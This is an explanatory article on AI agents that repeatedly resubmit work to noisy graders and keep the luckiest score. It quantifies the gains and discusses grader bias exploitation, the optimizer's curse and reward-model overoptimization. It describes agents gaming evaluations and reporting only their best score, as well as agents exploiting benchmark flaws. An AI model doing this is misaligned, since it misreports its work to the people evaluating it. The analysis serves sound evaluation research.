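# Agents That Resample Noisy Graders Until They Get a Lucky Score

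## What is a noisy grader, and what does it mean to resample one?

A grader is anything that returns a score or a pass for a piece of work. It may be a language model that marks essays, a test suite, a benchmark run, or a reward model, which gives an answer a number for how good it is. Developers use graders to rank AI systems, train them and decide which version of a program to keep. Many graders are noisy, which means the same work can get a different score when it is graded again.

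An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in steps without a person directing each one. Suppose an agent has to write an essay, which a language-model judge marks out of 100. The agent submits the essay and gets 68, then submits the same file again and gets 77. If it is allowed to choose which mark to report, it gains nine points without improving the essay.

Each score has three parts:

score = true quality + bias + noise

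Noise is the part of the grader's error that changes from one grading of the same work to the next, and it averages out to zero over many gradings. Bias is the part that stays the same every time, such as a tendency to give long essays higher marks. True quality is the average score the work would get over endless independent gradings by the same grader, minus the bias. Suppose the essay would average 72 over endless gradings, and 2 of those points come from its length. Its true quality is then 70, and the two marks are 70 + 2 − 4 and 70 + 2 + 5. The agent can't see this breakdown, but it can be sure that the nine-point difference is all noise, because quality and bias were the same both times.

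*The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that improve their own prompts and tools, uses nearly the same equation. It defines true quality as the expected score over repeated evaluations, so true quality includes the grader's bias. That is harmless when studying luck, but less so when judging whether a score is right.

Resampling means getting another score from a noisy grader for the same or trivially changed work. It helps the agent only if the noise in the new score is independent of the scores already seen. If the grading service stores its first reply and sends it back, the agent gets 68 again.

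### Where the randomness comes from

A language model writes its verdict one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks something other than the most likely token. The random picks depend on a number called the seed, so changing the seed can change the picks. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve LLM judges score student essays several times each at temperature 0.7, then repeated part of the work at temperature zero. The random picks accounted for 38% to 100% of the variance between repeated scores, depending on the judge.

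Output often varies between runs even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most likely token. Computers round numbers after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c) in the last digit. Servers also process requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the same request may be batched with different requests on each run, and so produce slightly different results. The difference matters only where two tokens are almost tied as the most likely, but one changed token can change the rest of a judge's reasoning.

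Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, isolated this effect in a small model. Running the same input alone twice changed nothing over 32,640 steps. Running it in a batch of 32 changed the top token at 62 steps, all near-ties. That rate of 0.19% matters because a long answer has hundreds or thousands of steps. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, tested how the rounding affects final results by running models at temperature zero on twelve combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. In a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition varied with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of about 9 percentage points. The variation disappeared in a 32-bit format. These models were solving problems, not grading, but a judge that reasons at length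 uses the same arithmetic.

The arithmetic is deterministic. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty point out that a batch of a given shape produces the same result every time, and that batching made no difference at some input lengths. The variation comes from traffic on the server, which the agent neither sees nor controls. To the agent, this variation is effectively noise, though perhaps with only a handful of possible outcomes.

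Other graders are noisy for different reasons. Some score a training recipe by training a model with it and measuring the result, so the score depends on the training seed. In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021), Picard trained the same small image classifier with 10,000 different seeds. Accuracy ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%, a gap that Picard says computer-vision researchers widely treat as a significant improvement. Most runs were close to the average of about 90%, and scores near the extremes were rare. Picard also lists the random split between training and test data as a source of variation. For example, a system that answers 80% of all possible questions correctly will average 80% on random sets of 100 questions, with a standard deviation of 4 points.

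Even software tests, which look more objective, can be noisy. Programmers have long complained of flaky tests, which both pass and fail on the same version of the code. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) includes 86 such tests of whole applications, and *AgentAssay* (2026) cites research putting flaky failures at 2–16% of all test failures in large projects. The cause may lie outside the code. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) lists earlier findings that network availability, computing resources and the installation of outside software packages affect test results. A grader that scores programs by speed is also noisy because the measured time depends on what else the machine is doing.

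### How often language-model judges disagree with themselves

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 of how often a grader changes its verdict when rerun range from almost never to more than a third of the time. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran three openly available judges three times each with identical prompts and settings. One task was to pick the better of two chatbot conversations or call a tie. The most consistent judge, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict all three times in 61.3% of cases.

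Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models to compare 29 pairs of answers, 50 times per pair. On average, 13.6% of verdicts disagreed with the judge's majority verdict for that pair. Around three in ten questions never produced a dissenting verdict, while 28% produced one more than a fifth of the time. Setting the temperature to zero cut the average to 2.8% for one judge and 7.9% for the other. These figures probably overstate the noise in ordinary use. Yagubyan deliberately chose closely matched answers and shuffled their order between trials, so some of the disagreement may reflect a preference for whichever answer came first.

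Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran a cleaner test, with temperature zero, fixed answers in a fixed order, and ten runs of each comparison. Ayyagari measured the share of pairs of runs that disagree, which gives a higher figure than Yagubyan's measure for the same behavior (one dissenting verdict in ten is 10% by Yagubyan's count and 20% by Ayyagari's). On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 user prompts, the disagreement rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 4.9%. Nearly all of its verdicts were the same in every run, but on the items where the verdict ever changed, the rate was about 40%. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a rate of only 0.13% on the same benchmark, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had rates of 5–10% across benchmarks. The true rates may be higher, because Ayyagari did nothing to prevent the service from reusing stored replies, which would hide disagreements.

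When runs are further apart, changes in the hosting service can also affect scores. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), an unchanged GPT-4.1 judge gave different outcomes in May and August on about 19% of Arena-Hard prompts, and a change in the service could explain part of that difference. Variation can also be much smaller. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) reports that re-sending prompts from a pilot changed 7 of 1,152 scores for GPT-5.5, 8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 12 for Claude Opus 4.5. A revised form of the request may partly explain even those few changes.

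For an agent submitting an essay, the spread of numerical scores matters more than flipped verdicts. Yagubyan's judges, scoring single answers out of 10 at temperature 1, had a standard deviation of about 0.6 on repeat scores. If the noise is normally distributed, two gradings of the same work on a 100-point scale would differ by nine points or more (68 and 77, for example) about 29% of the time. Sunkavalli's essay judges had a standard deviation of about 43 on a 1,000-point scale, so their scores would differ by that much about 14% of the time.

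*Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) had Gemini 3.8 Flash mark 435 geometry exams four times each, using 28 yes-or-no criteria instead of an overall impression. Nearly half the students (49%) got the same total all four times, and the average gap between a student's highest and lowest total was 1.06 points out of 40, so a large change in score from this grader would be very surprising. The yes-or-no criteria probably explain much of this agreement, though geometry is also easier to mark consistently than prose.

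Whole-benchmark scores vary much less than scores for single items, because the noise in thousands of items largely cancels. *ListQA* (2026) reports five re-scorings of 9,045 answers from each of three models. Between 86% and 90% of answers got the same score all five times, and no model's overall score shifted by more than 0.0017 on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent can therefore gain far more from luck by resubmitting a single essay than by rerunning a large benchmark.

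### Regrading, trivial copies and new candidates

An agent that sends a grader ten submissions and keeps the highest score could be doing any of several things, and the log of scores may look the same for all of them.

It may be regrading: the file is identical each time, and every difference between the scores is noise.

An agent may resample by submitting trivially changed copies of its work, with an extra blank line or a renamed variable. This gets around a grader that stores its replies or is fully repeatable. Ayyagari recommends the same trick to honest researchers, who can add a meaningless string to each prompt to make sure that every reply is new. Copies complicate the definitions a little. If a repeatable grader gives the version with the blank line a high score, it will do so every time, so the luck looks like bias. Grading another equally trivial copy is the only way to tell that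 it was luck. An agent can also resample this way without meaning to. Picard argues that researchers who keep tweaking a model may be inadvertently searching for a lucky seed, even when none of the tweaks affects accuracy.

The agent may instead submit different candidates, such as ten essays with different arguments. Some are better than others, so choosing the highest scorer can bring a real improvement, even if its score is partly luck. This method, called best-of-n selection, is standard and often useful.

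Whether training again with a new seed counts as regrading depends on what is being submitted. It does if the submission is a training recipe. If the submission is the trained model, a new seed produces a new candidate, and the model with 90.83% accuracy might truly be a little better than the models trained with other seeds.

### Exploiting noise and exploiting bias

An agent can also raise its score by learning what the grader wrongly rewards. Zeng and colleagues found many examples when they audited large gains that self-improving agents had made on benchmarks. For each gain, they picked the one-sentence instruction that seemed most responsible and added it to the original agent. This recovered a median of 90% of the gain. The instruction typically exploited a flaw in the evaluation, such as a grader that gave credit for only one answer format. After the researchers repaired the evaluations,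 the median gain fell from 17.6 percentage points to 0.8.

Exploiting bias in this way requires the work to have some particular feature, and the gain persists through regrading until someone fixes the grader. An agent can exploit noise with any essay, even a bad one, and without knowing how the judge works. But that gain doesn't carry over to a new grading. If the judge grades the 77-point essay once more, the expected score for that grading alone is still 72.

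The two errors can also differ greatly in size within the same grader. Sunkavalli's twelve judges differed in average severity by up to 219 points out of 1,000, about five times the standard deviation of their repeat scores. On average, Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked 189 points below the human reference and Llama 3.3 marked 30 above it. The human marks came from online essay-correction platforms and are imperfect, but the gap between the judges does not depend on them. A judge can therefore be very consistent and still be wrong, which is why *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) measures a judge's agreement with itself separately from its agreement with people.

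### When repeated grading is legitimate

Asking a noisy grader more than once is often good practice. Averaging independent scores reduces the noise, and averaging nine of them cuts the standard deviation to a third. For verdicts, a majority vote also reduces noise. In Yagubyan's data, a single verdict matched the majority of 50 trials 86.6% of the time, and a vote of eleven matched it 95% of the time. Haldar and Hockenmaier checked votes against human labels on a task of spotting factual errors in summaries. For all three judges, a majority vote of three runs was 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points more accurate than a typical single run. Switching off random sampling, a more obvious way to reduce noise, made each judge slightly less accurate than its typical single run.

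Re-testing is honest when the agent reports the results of all its gradings, and it becomes score shopping when the agent reports only the highest score. Suppose the agent submits its essay six times and gets 68, 77, 71, 73, 70 and 74. The average is about 72, close to the average that endless gradings would give, and the reader can use the spread to judge how far to trust it. Reporting only the 77 discards the five scores that show it was unusually high. A reader who sees only that score cannot tell whether the essay was graded once or sixty times.

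The average of repeated scores converges on true quality plus bias, so in the example it settles on 72 instead of the true 70. As Sunkavalli puts it, "replication sharpens a biased estimate". The remedy for the remaining error is to calibrate the judge against human marks.

Retries are a harder case because there is often a good reason for them, such as a network failure during the test. But if an agent reruns every failure and never reruns a pass, it can correct unlucky failures but not lucky passes, and some work will pass that would fail on most gradings. A fair rule defines in advance what counts as a broken run and applies the same check to passes and failures.

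## How much can regrading the same work raise its score?

In this example, an essay has a true quality of 70 and the pass mark is 80. The judge is unbiased, and its noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5. An agent submits the same file k times and keeps the best score. The noise in each score is independent of the noise in the others. A standard deviation of 5 is realistic, since on a 100-point scale it was about 6 for Yagubyan's judges and 4.3 for Sunkavalli's.

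### The chance of a lucky pass

The essay passes only if the noise is at least +10, or two standard deviations above average, which happens in 2.3% of gradings. Each such pass is a false pass, meaning that the work's true quality is below the pass mark.

Call this probability p. One grading fails with probability 1 − p, so k independent gradings all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one pass is therefore

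1 − (1 − p)^k

The chance of at least one pass is 21% with ten tries, 50% with 30, and 90% with 100. When p, the chance of passing on a single try, is small, the chance of at least one pass reaches one half after about 0.7/p tries. An agent that resubmits until it passes needs 44 tries on average, and it doesn't have to know p or plan the number of tries in advance.

These chances depend heavily on how noisy the judge is. If the standard deviation were 6, the work would pass a single grading 4.8% of the time and at least one of ten gradings 39% of the time. At 4.3, the figures would be 1.0% and 10%.

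Examiners of people have the same problem. In *Resitting a high-stakes postgraduate medical examination on multiple occasions*, McManus and Ludka (2012) compare repeated resits to a game in which a player must throw a six to start, where eventually throwing one takes no skill. They also cite a South Korean woman who passed a driving theory test on her 950th attempt. They studied a British medical examination with no limit on resits and found that candidates kept improving until about their tenth attempt at the first paper, so their later passes reflected both learning and luck. An unchanged essay does not improve between gradings, so if regrading gets it a pass, that is due to luck alone.

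### The expected best score

The best of k scores is below some value x only if all k scores are below x. If one score is below x with probability F(x), the best is below x with probability F(x)^k. Averaging over that distribution gives

expected best score = 70 + 5 × m(k)

where m(k) is the expected maximum of k draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

The higher of two scores equals their average plus half the gap between them. For two gradings, the expected average is 70 and the expected gap is 10/√π, or about 5.6 points, so the expected best score is 72.8. Michelen (2019), in *A Short Note on the Average Maximal Number of Balls*, lists exact values up to k = 5 and notes that no general formula appears to be known. For larger k, a computer can find the expected best score numerically.

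| Gradings (k) | m(k) | Expected best score | Estimate using √(2 ln k) | Chance of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 2.3% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 72.8 | 75.9 | 4.5% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 74.2 | 77.4 | 6.7% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 75.8 | 79.0 | 11% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 77.7 | 80.7 | 21% |
| 30 | 2.04 | 80.2 | 83.0 | 50% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 82.5 | 85.2 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 86.2 | 88.6 | over 99.9% |

The fourth column replaces m(k) with a common approximation, √(2 ln k), where ln is the natural logarithm. The best of k draws should lie near the level that one draw in k exceeds. The chance of exceeding z standard deviations shrinks roughly like e^(−z²/2), and setting that equal to 1/k gives z = √(2 ln k). But the true chance is smaller than e^(−z²/2), so the approximation overstates the gain, by a factor of two at k = 2, 40% at k = 10 and 21% at k = 100. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018),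 a mathematics paper, includes a correction term that lowers the estimates of m(k) to 1.63 for ten draws and 2.56 for a hundred.

Most of the gain comes early. Each of k scores is equally likely to be the highest, so the kth try sets a new best with probability 1/k. The improvements also get smaller, and the average gain falls from 2.8 points on the second try to 0.27 on the tenth and 0.02 on the hundredth. An agent that stops after ten tries gets 61% of the gain it would get from a hundred.

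The chance of passing, by contrast, is the same on every try. An agent that has failed 89 times still has a 2.3% chance on the ninetieth. If each query takes time or money, an agent that wants a higher score should soon stop, but one that needs a pass has as much reason to continue as it had to start.

The best of many scores can also look misleadingly stable. The best of a hundred has a standard deviation of only about 2, compared with 5 for a single score. Someone who saw two of these best scores for the same essay might conclude that the judge was precise, even though both were about 12 points too high.

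We can check the formula against Picard's experiments with training seeds by treating each seed as a regrading of the same training recipe. The best of 10,000 seeds scored 3.5 standard deviations above the mean, while the formula predicts 3.9. Picard also trained three larger image classifiers with 50 seeds each, and their best runs scored 2.1 to 2.5 standard deviations above their means, while the formula predicts 2.25. For these three classifiers, a standard deviation was only about 0.1 percentage points of accuracy, so the best seeds beat the mean by only 0.2 to 0.3 points.

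The gain is always a multiple of the standard deviation, so it is small for scores that average over many items. In *ListQA*, the spread of five re-scorings of the full benchmark implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.0007 on a scale from 0 to 1. Keeping the best of a hundred re-scorings would add about 0.002. Averaging no longer keeps the gain small if the agent can choose the better result for each item. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, an unchanged rerun moved the overall score by about one point but changed the outcome on 21.2% of prompts. The rises and falls nearly canceled, but an agent allowed to combine the two runs could keep only the rises.

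### Noise that does not follow a bell curve

How much a hundred tries can raise a score depends on the shape of the noise distribution as well as its standard deviation. The next table compares four kinds of noise, all with a standard deviation of 5. The heavy-tailed one is Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard example of noise in which extreme values are fairly common.

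| Noise | Gain from 10 tries | Gain from 100 tries | Chance of reaching 80 in 100 tries | Chance of reaching 90 in 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 7.7 | 12.5 | 90% | 0.3% |
| Heavy-tailed | 7.3 | 18.1 | 87% | 27% |
| Any value from −8.7 to +8.7, equally likely | 7.1 | 8.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Either −5 or +5, equally likely | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0% | 0% |

Over ten tries, the first three distributions give nearly the same gain. Heavy-tailed noise gives slightly less than normal noise because more of its scores lie close to the average. The distributions differ more when the agent has many tries or the pass mark is far above the average. With a hundred tries, an agent almost never gets a score of 90 under normal noise, but gets one about a quarter of the time under heavy-tailed noise. Under heavy-tailed noise, ten times as many tries roughly doubles the gain.

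The expected best score cannot keep growing with more regrades on a scale capped at 100. Without the cap, the expected best of a thousand heavy-tailed draws would be about 110. The cap also limits gains more for good work than for bad, since an essay with a true quality of 97 can gain at most three points.

The last row of the table resembles a judge at temperature zero whose scores vary only with server traffic. If only two scores are possible, the agent will probably see the higher one within a few tries, and after that more queries can't raise its score.

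Coarse scores can help or hinder the agent, depending on where the steps fall. If the judge rounds every score to the nearest five, a 77.5 becomes an 80, so the chance of passing rises from 2.3% to 6.7% on one grading and from 21% to 50% over ten. With a pass mark of 81, the same rounding would hurt, because the essay would need at least 82.5 before rounding to reach 85. If the noise is much smaller than the steps, work in the middle of a step gets the same score almost every time.

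Real judges can use few distinct scores and still sometimes give the same work very different ones. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, Kim (2026) had a small Gemini model score computer-made copies of tables from 0 to 100, at temperature zero. On one dataset, the judge used only 12 different values in 3,806 scores. Kim then had 312 of the copies scored three more times each. All three scores agreed for 69% of them, and the gap between the highest and lowest averaged 2.6 points. But the 95th percentile of the gap was 10 points, about twice what normal noise with the same average gap would give, and the largest gap was 25. An agent regrading such work would usually get the same score and occasionally a much higher one.

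That pattern has two possible explanations. Every copy might have a small chance of a big jump, so an agent that kept resubmitting would eventually get one for any copy. Or a minority of copies might be hard to judge, while the scores of the rest hardly ever change. Yagubyan's judges were uneven in this second way, with most of their dissenting verdicts coming from about half of the questions. Suppose half of all essays with a true quality of 70 had scores with a standard deviation of 2 and the other half 6.8, which gives 5 overall. Ten tries would get 26% of the essays past the mark, slightly more than in the running example. A hundred tries would get only 50% past, because the steady half would almost never pass.

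Some judges score so consistently that regrading gives an agent almost no chance of a higher score. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, two small open models each scored 300 answers three times on a 100-point scale. One gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and the other did so for 92.3%. They also scored the answers an average of 23 and 9.5 points higher than people did, so exploiting their bias would be far more promising than regrading.

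### When the gradings share their luck

The calculations so far assume that every score is independent. Often, though, gradings in the same session share some of their luck. For example, a benchmark might choose 100 random questions each morning and use them all day. Rerunning an AI system that afternoon changes the random choices in its answers but not the questions, so an unusually easy set would raise every score that day.

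*Improving the Power of Bonferroni Adjustments under Joint Normality and Exchangeability* (2026), a statistics paper, uses a simple model of such draws. Applied to the essay, it gives

score on try i = 70 + 5 × (√ρ × Z + √(1 − ρ) × Zᵢ)

Here Z is the shared luck, Zᵢ is the new luck on each try, and both are standard normal. The number ρ (rho), between 0 and 1, is the share of the noise variance that the tries have in common, and also the correlation between any two scores. Picking the best try does nothing to Z, which is the same for all of them and averages zero over many sessions. Only the other part contributes to the gain:

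expected best score = 70 + 5 × √(1 − ρ) × m(k)

If half the variance is shared, the expected best score from a hundred tries falls from 82.5 to 78.9. The chance of a pass falls from 21% to 13% for ten tries and from 90% to 38% for a hundred. If all the variance is shared (ρ = 1), as when the service returns a stored reply, regrading cannot raise the score. The agent may be able to reduce the effect of shared luck by spreading its tries over several sessions, since each session has a new Z.

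Someone checking an agent's scores will rarely know ρ, but they can still use the crude approximation. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* notes that the standard deviation times √(2 ln k) is an upper limit on the expected maximum of k normal draws with mean zero, whether or not they are correlated. In the running example, the expected gain from a hundred tries therefore cannot exceed 15.2 points. The limit does not cover heavy-tailed noise.

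### Why borderline work gains most from a pass mark

With independent normal noise, and ignoring the ends of the scale, keeping the highest of ten gradings adds 7.7 points on average to any essay's score, whether the essay is good or bad. How much this raises the chance of passing depends on how far the essay is from the pass mark.

| True quality | Passes in 1 try | Passes within 10 | Passes within 100 |
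|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.003% | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| 65 | 0.1% | 1.3% | 13% |
| 70 | 2.3% | 21% | 90% |
| 75 | 16% | 82% | over 99.9% |
| 79 | 42% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |

Ten tries make the essay at 60 nearly ten times as likely to pass, but its chance is still almost zero. The essay at 75 gains 66 percentage points. An essay at 79 gains a little less, because it already had a good chance of passing on its first try.

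Tighe, McManus and colleagues (2010), in *The standard error of measurement is a more appropriate measure of quality*, simulated 10,000 candidates sitting a fairly accurate examination twice. The candidates' true abilities averaged 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the pass mark was 60%. Measurement error had a standard deviation of about 3 points. On the first sitting, 1,565 candidates passed. On the second, with their abilities unchanged, 471 candidates went from failing to passing and 458 from passing to failing. The changes were concentrated near the pass mark. If candidates could keep their better result, as an agent can when only its best score counts, the number of passes would rise by 30% to 2,036.

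Repeated tries also make a pass less informative. Suppose a judge receives equal numbers of essays with true qualities of 70 and 85, and an agent resubmits each failure until it passes or runs out of tries. With one try each, 84% of the better essays and 2.3% of the weaker ones pass, so about 3% of passes go to weaker essays. With ten tries, nearly all the better essays pass, but so do 21% of the weaker ones, which then make up 17% of passes. With a hundred tries, weaker essays make up 47% of passes, close to the 50% that would result if the judge passed every essay. The judge's error rate on a single grading is the same in all three cases, so that rate alone doesn't show whether its passes can be trusted.

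## When candidates differ, does picking the highest score pick the best one?

In best-of-n selection, the winner's lead comes partly from real quality and partly from luck. Economists and decision analysts studied how the two combine long before anyone used language models as judges.

### From oil leases to the optimizer's curse

Oil companies bid for drilling rights without knowing how much oil the land holds. If their estimates are right on average and companies with higher estimates bid more, the highest bidder is likely to have overestimated the reserves and may pay more than the lease is worth. This is called the winner's curse. Thaler (1988) credits the idea to Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three Atlantic Richfield engineers who published it in 1971. According to AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, the company had won everything it bid for in one sale, which strained its budget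 for a couple of years, and the engineers were assigned to prevent a repeat. *On Competitive Bidding* later supported their hypothesis with a more general mathematical model. Thaler suggests demonstrating the effect by auctioning a jar of coins to a class. The average bid will very probably be well below the value of the coins, and the winning bid above it.

Even without rival bidders, an agent choosing among its own essays makes a similar mistake if it takes the top score at face value. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that when people choose the option with the highest estimated value, they should expect it to be worth less than the estimate. This is true even if every estimate is unbiased, because options with lucky estimates are more likely to be chosen. Gelman (2026), in a blog post of the same name, points out that the top option may still be the best choice,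 and that the mistake is to expect too much of it.

Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper gives simulated results for three options with evenly spaced true values. Suppose the options are essays and the judge's noise has a standard deviation of 5 points, as in the running example. If the essays' true qualities are 65, 70 and 75, the highest score goes to the best essay 73% of the time and exceeds the winner's true quality by 2.7 points on average. With gaps of 10 points, the judge picks the best essay 92% of the time and the overestimate falls to about 1 point. If all three essays are equally good, the overestimate rises to 4.2 points. The original paper understated the overestimate because of a simulation error, giving only 1.1 points for 5-point gaps.

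### How much of the winner's lead is real

If quality and noise are both normally distributed, there is an exact formula for how much of the winner's lead is real. Let the candidates' true qualities have mean μ and variance t². The judge adds independent noise with mean zero and variance s², the same for every candidate, so the scores have variance t² + s². Each candidate's quality can be split into a part that its score predicts and a remainder:

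quality − μ = b × (score − μ) + remainder

Choose b so that the remainder is uncorrelated with the score. That requires b to equal the covariance of quality and score divided by the variance of the score. The covariance is t², because the noise is unrelated to quality, so

b = t² / (t² + s²)

For normal variables like these, uncorrelated means independent. The remainder therefore averages zero whatever the score is, even if it is the highest of n. That leaves

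winner's true gain = t² / (t² + s²) × winner's apparent gain

where both gains are averages, measured from μ. The average apparent gain is √(t² + s²) × m(n), with m(n) taken from the earlier table of expected maximums.

With t = s = 1 and ten candidates, the apparent gain is √2 × 1.54 = 2.18 and the true gain is half that, 1.09. If the agent could see true quality, it would pick a candidate 1.54 above average, so choosing by a single noisy score achieves 71% of the possible improvement. Regrading the same work is the case t = 0, where none of the apparent gain is real.

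The next table applies the formula to essays whose true qualities average 70 with a standard deviation of 5. It ignores the cap at 100 points.

| Standard deviation of noise | Winner of 10: score | Winner of 10: true quality | Winner of 100: score | Winner of 100: true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.7 | 77.7 | 82.5 | 82.5 |
| 2.5 | 78.6 | 76.9 | 84.0 | 81.2 |
| 5 | 80.9 | 75.4 | 87.7 | 78.9 |
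| 10 | 87.2 | 73.4 | 98.0 | 75.6 |

A noisier judge gives the winner a higher score but picks a worse essay. The winner is still better than average in every row, and it is better when picked from a hundred candidates than from ten. A candidate's expected quality always rises with its score, so an agent that has seen one score for each candidate can't do better than to pick the highest.

An agent limited to ten gradings could instead write five essays and have each graded twice. Averaging the two scores halves the noise variance, but the agent has fewer essays to choose from. With a standard deviation of 5 for both quality and noise, the winner's true quality would average 74.7, compared with 75.4 for ten essays graded once. Writing fewer essays and having each graded twice is better only when the standard deviation of the noise is more than about 2.5 times that of quality, unless essays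 take a lot of work to write.

### When the highest score becomes a poor guide

If the noise is independent of quality, picking the highest score does at least as well on average as picking at random. Improving one candidate while everyone's noise stays the same raises its score, so it can't become less likely to win. Better candidates are therefore at least as likely to be picked as worse ones. This holds for any noise distribution, but the advantage over a random pick can be very small.

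One reason that picking the highest score can fail to pick the best candidate is that some scores are noisier than others. Suppose the judge's noise has a standard deviation of 5 for one essay and 15 for another, perhaps because the second is hard to follow. The first scores 76 and the second 84. If qualities are distributed as in the table, the formula gives an expected quality of 70 + 0.5 × 6 = 73 for the first essay and 70 + 0.1 × 14 = 71.4 for the second, so the first is the better choice despite its lower score.

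Subtracting a penalty from each score in proportion to its noise can still lead to bad choices. In *Reward Selection with Noisy Observations*, Azizzadenesheli, Dang and colleagues (2026) studied a model in which each candidate has a hidden value and one unbiased estimate with normal noise of known size. They proved that picking the highest estimate, with or without the penalty, can be arbitrarily bad compared with the best possible rule. For example, if the penalty is two standard deviations, about thirty equally noisy candidates are enough for the luckiest one's error to offset it. A simple threshold rule guarantees a constant fraction of what someone who knew the true values would get, provided that not too many candidates have extremely noisy estimates. Without that condition, even a chooser who knows how the values are distributed can't guarantee a constant fraction.

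If each grading has fresh noise, a simpler remedy is also available to the agent: regrading the noisiest contenders and averaging each one's scores.

Rare but very large errors are another cause. Suppose a judge is perfectly accurate, except that it mistakenly gives 100 to 1% of essays, good and bad alike. An agent with a few candidates will probably never see this mistake. An agent with a thousand almost certainly will, and it will then pick an essay that is no better than average. If the essays average 70 with a standard deviation of 5, the winner's expected quality is

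70 + 0.99ⁿ × 5 × m(n)

because selection works only if none of the n essays triggers the mistake. Expected quality is 77.0 with ten candidates, peaks at 77.7 with a little over twenty, and falls to 74.6 with a hundred and 70.0 with a thousand. The winner's score keeps rising throughout.

If the judge makes the mistake at random, grading the winner again will usually expose it. But if an odd phrase in the essay causes the mistake, the essay will get 100 every time it is graded.

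For selection to do worse than a random pick, the error has to be related to quality. Suppose the judge likes long essays, and that padding makes them worse. Say this bias has a standard deviation of 10 points across essays, twice that of quality, and a correlation of −0.7 with quality. The same derivation now gives

true gain / apparent gain = (t² + c) / (variance of scores)

where c is the covariance of bias and quality, here −35. The ratio is (25 − 35)/55, or about −0.18. The winner of ten essays scores 81.4 on average but has a true quality of only 67.9, about two points worse than an essay chosen at random. More candidates make it worse still.

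### Best-of-n against a fixed reward model

Developers often use best-of-n with a reward model as the grader, and it can work well. OpenAI reports that for WebGPT, a model that browsed the web to answer questions, picking the highest-scoring of 64 answers worked better than training the model by reinforcement learning on the same kind of score.

In all the reward-model experiments below, the error in an answer's score stays the same when the answer is regraded. A reward model is normally deterministic, so it gives the same answer the same score each time, apart from tiny rounding differences. Regrading therefore can't reveal which high scores are mistakes.

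Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments are expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's comparisons of pairs of answers. They then picked the best of n answers according to a proxy and scored the winner with the gold model. As n grew, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score first rose and then fell. They called this fall in the gold score overoptimization.

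Gao and colleagues described the curve with a short formula. They measured the strength of selection by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it compares the selected answers with the model's ordinary ones. For best-of-n it is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

which is 1.4 for ten candidates, 5.9 for a thousand and 10 for 60,000. If d is the square root of the KL, the change in gold score is

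d × (α − β × d)

where α and β depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at its starting point at twice that distance. For a proxy whose best n is 10, the formula implies that about 740 candidates would cancel out the entire improvement, and that still more would leave the answers worse than a single random one. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it with up to 60,000 candidates, where it predicted the results well. Larger proxies and more training data reduced the damage.

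They also derived the fraction t²/(t² + s²) and used it to diagnose the proxies' errors. If a proxy's only flaw were independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would always rise with the proxy score. The gold score fell, so the errors must have either had a different distribution or been related to the answers' quality.

### Finding the best n

When the curve has a peak, the obvious response is to stop there. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) explicitly connects best-of-n with the winner's curse and introduces HedgeTune, a method for finding the peak. A developer first collects a batch of answers with both proxy scores and true scores, then replaces each proxy score with its percentile, u, between 0 and 1. With n answers, the winner's percentile has probability density n × uⁿ⁻¹, so one batch is enough to estimate the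 winner's true quality for any n. HedgeTune then finds the n at which adding another candidate stops helping.

One test used 60,000 answers to a single prompt and a proxy that was made misleading only for the top 5% of scores. A tuned, softer version of best-of-n, which favors high scorers without always choosing the top one, beat ordinary best-of-n by 10% starting at around 50 candidates. Tuning also found the peak when proxy models were trained on preference data with a quarter of the labels wrong. The main drawback is that the developer needs true scores for the calibration batch, from people or from a better and more expensive grader.

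Khalaf and colleagues also present a theorem that the curve has at most one turning point, whatever the true reward, but this is too general. Suppose answers are good if their proxy score is between the 50th and 90th percentiles or above the 99.9th, and bad otherwise. The chance that the winner is good is 61% for three candidates, 5% for fifty and 99% for five thousand. Real proxies may rarely behave like this, but a method that looks for a single peak could miss a better one.

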